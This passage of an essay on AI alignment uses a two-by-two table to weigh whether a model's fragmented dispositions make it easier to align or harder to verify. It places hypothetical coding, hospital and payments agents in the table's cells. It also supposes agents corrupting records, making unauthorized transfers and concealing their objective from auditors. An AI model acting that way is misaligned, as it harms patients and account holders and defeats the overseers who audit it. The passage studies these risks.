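| **Good dispositions can stop a bad one in time** | Only "easier to align" holds | Both hold |
| **A bad disposition can do serious harm first** | Neither holds | Only "harder to verify" holds |

A supervised coding assistant could belong in either cell of the top row. Its mistakes are usually reversible, and a reviewer's questions, such as whether every test passed, give its better dispositions a chance to affect what it does. If its bad habits all come from one known set of training tasks, an auditor can find them fairly easily. If they depend on odd combinations of wording and task length, the model may still be good enough to use, but nobody can predict with much confidence how it will behave in unusual cases.

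The hospital agent is closer to the bottom right, because one wrong command could corrupt thousands of records and the combination that makes it continue may never have come up in testing. Having 19 good dispositions doesn't prevent this if the twentieth determines what the agent does when the check fails. An agent that makes payments might be at the bottom left if deadlines are its only trigger. The auditor can find the problem quickly, but even one unauthorized transfer could be unacceptable.

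Whether fragmentation makes auditing easier or harder depends partly on what the realistic alternative is. Fragmentation makes the auditor's work much harder if the alternative is a model with a simple objective that shows up in every context. But if the alternative is a model that deliberately conceals its objective, many shallow habits might be easier to audit, especially if the auditor has the training data.

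A model can also move from one cell to another. If reflection merged its heuristics into one goal, evidence might carry over better, but the good dispositions that restrained the bad ones might no longer exist separately. A change in permissions can have as large an effect without altering the model. Giving the coding agent the power to delete a production database moves it from the top row to the bottom, even though an audit from the week before would still describe its dispositions correctly.
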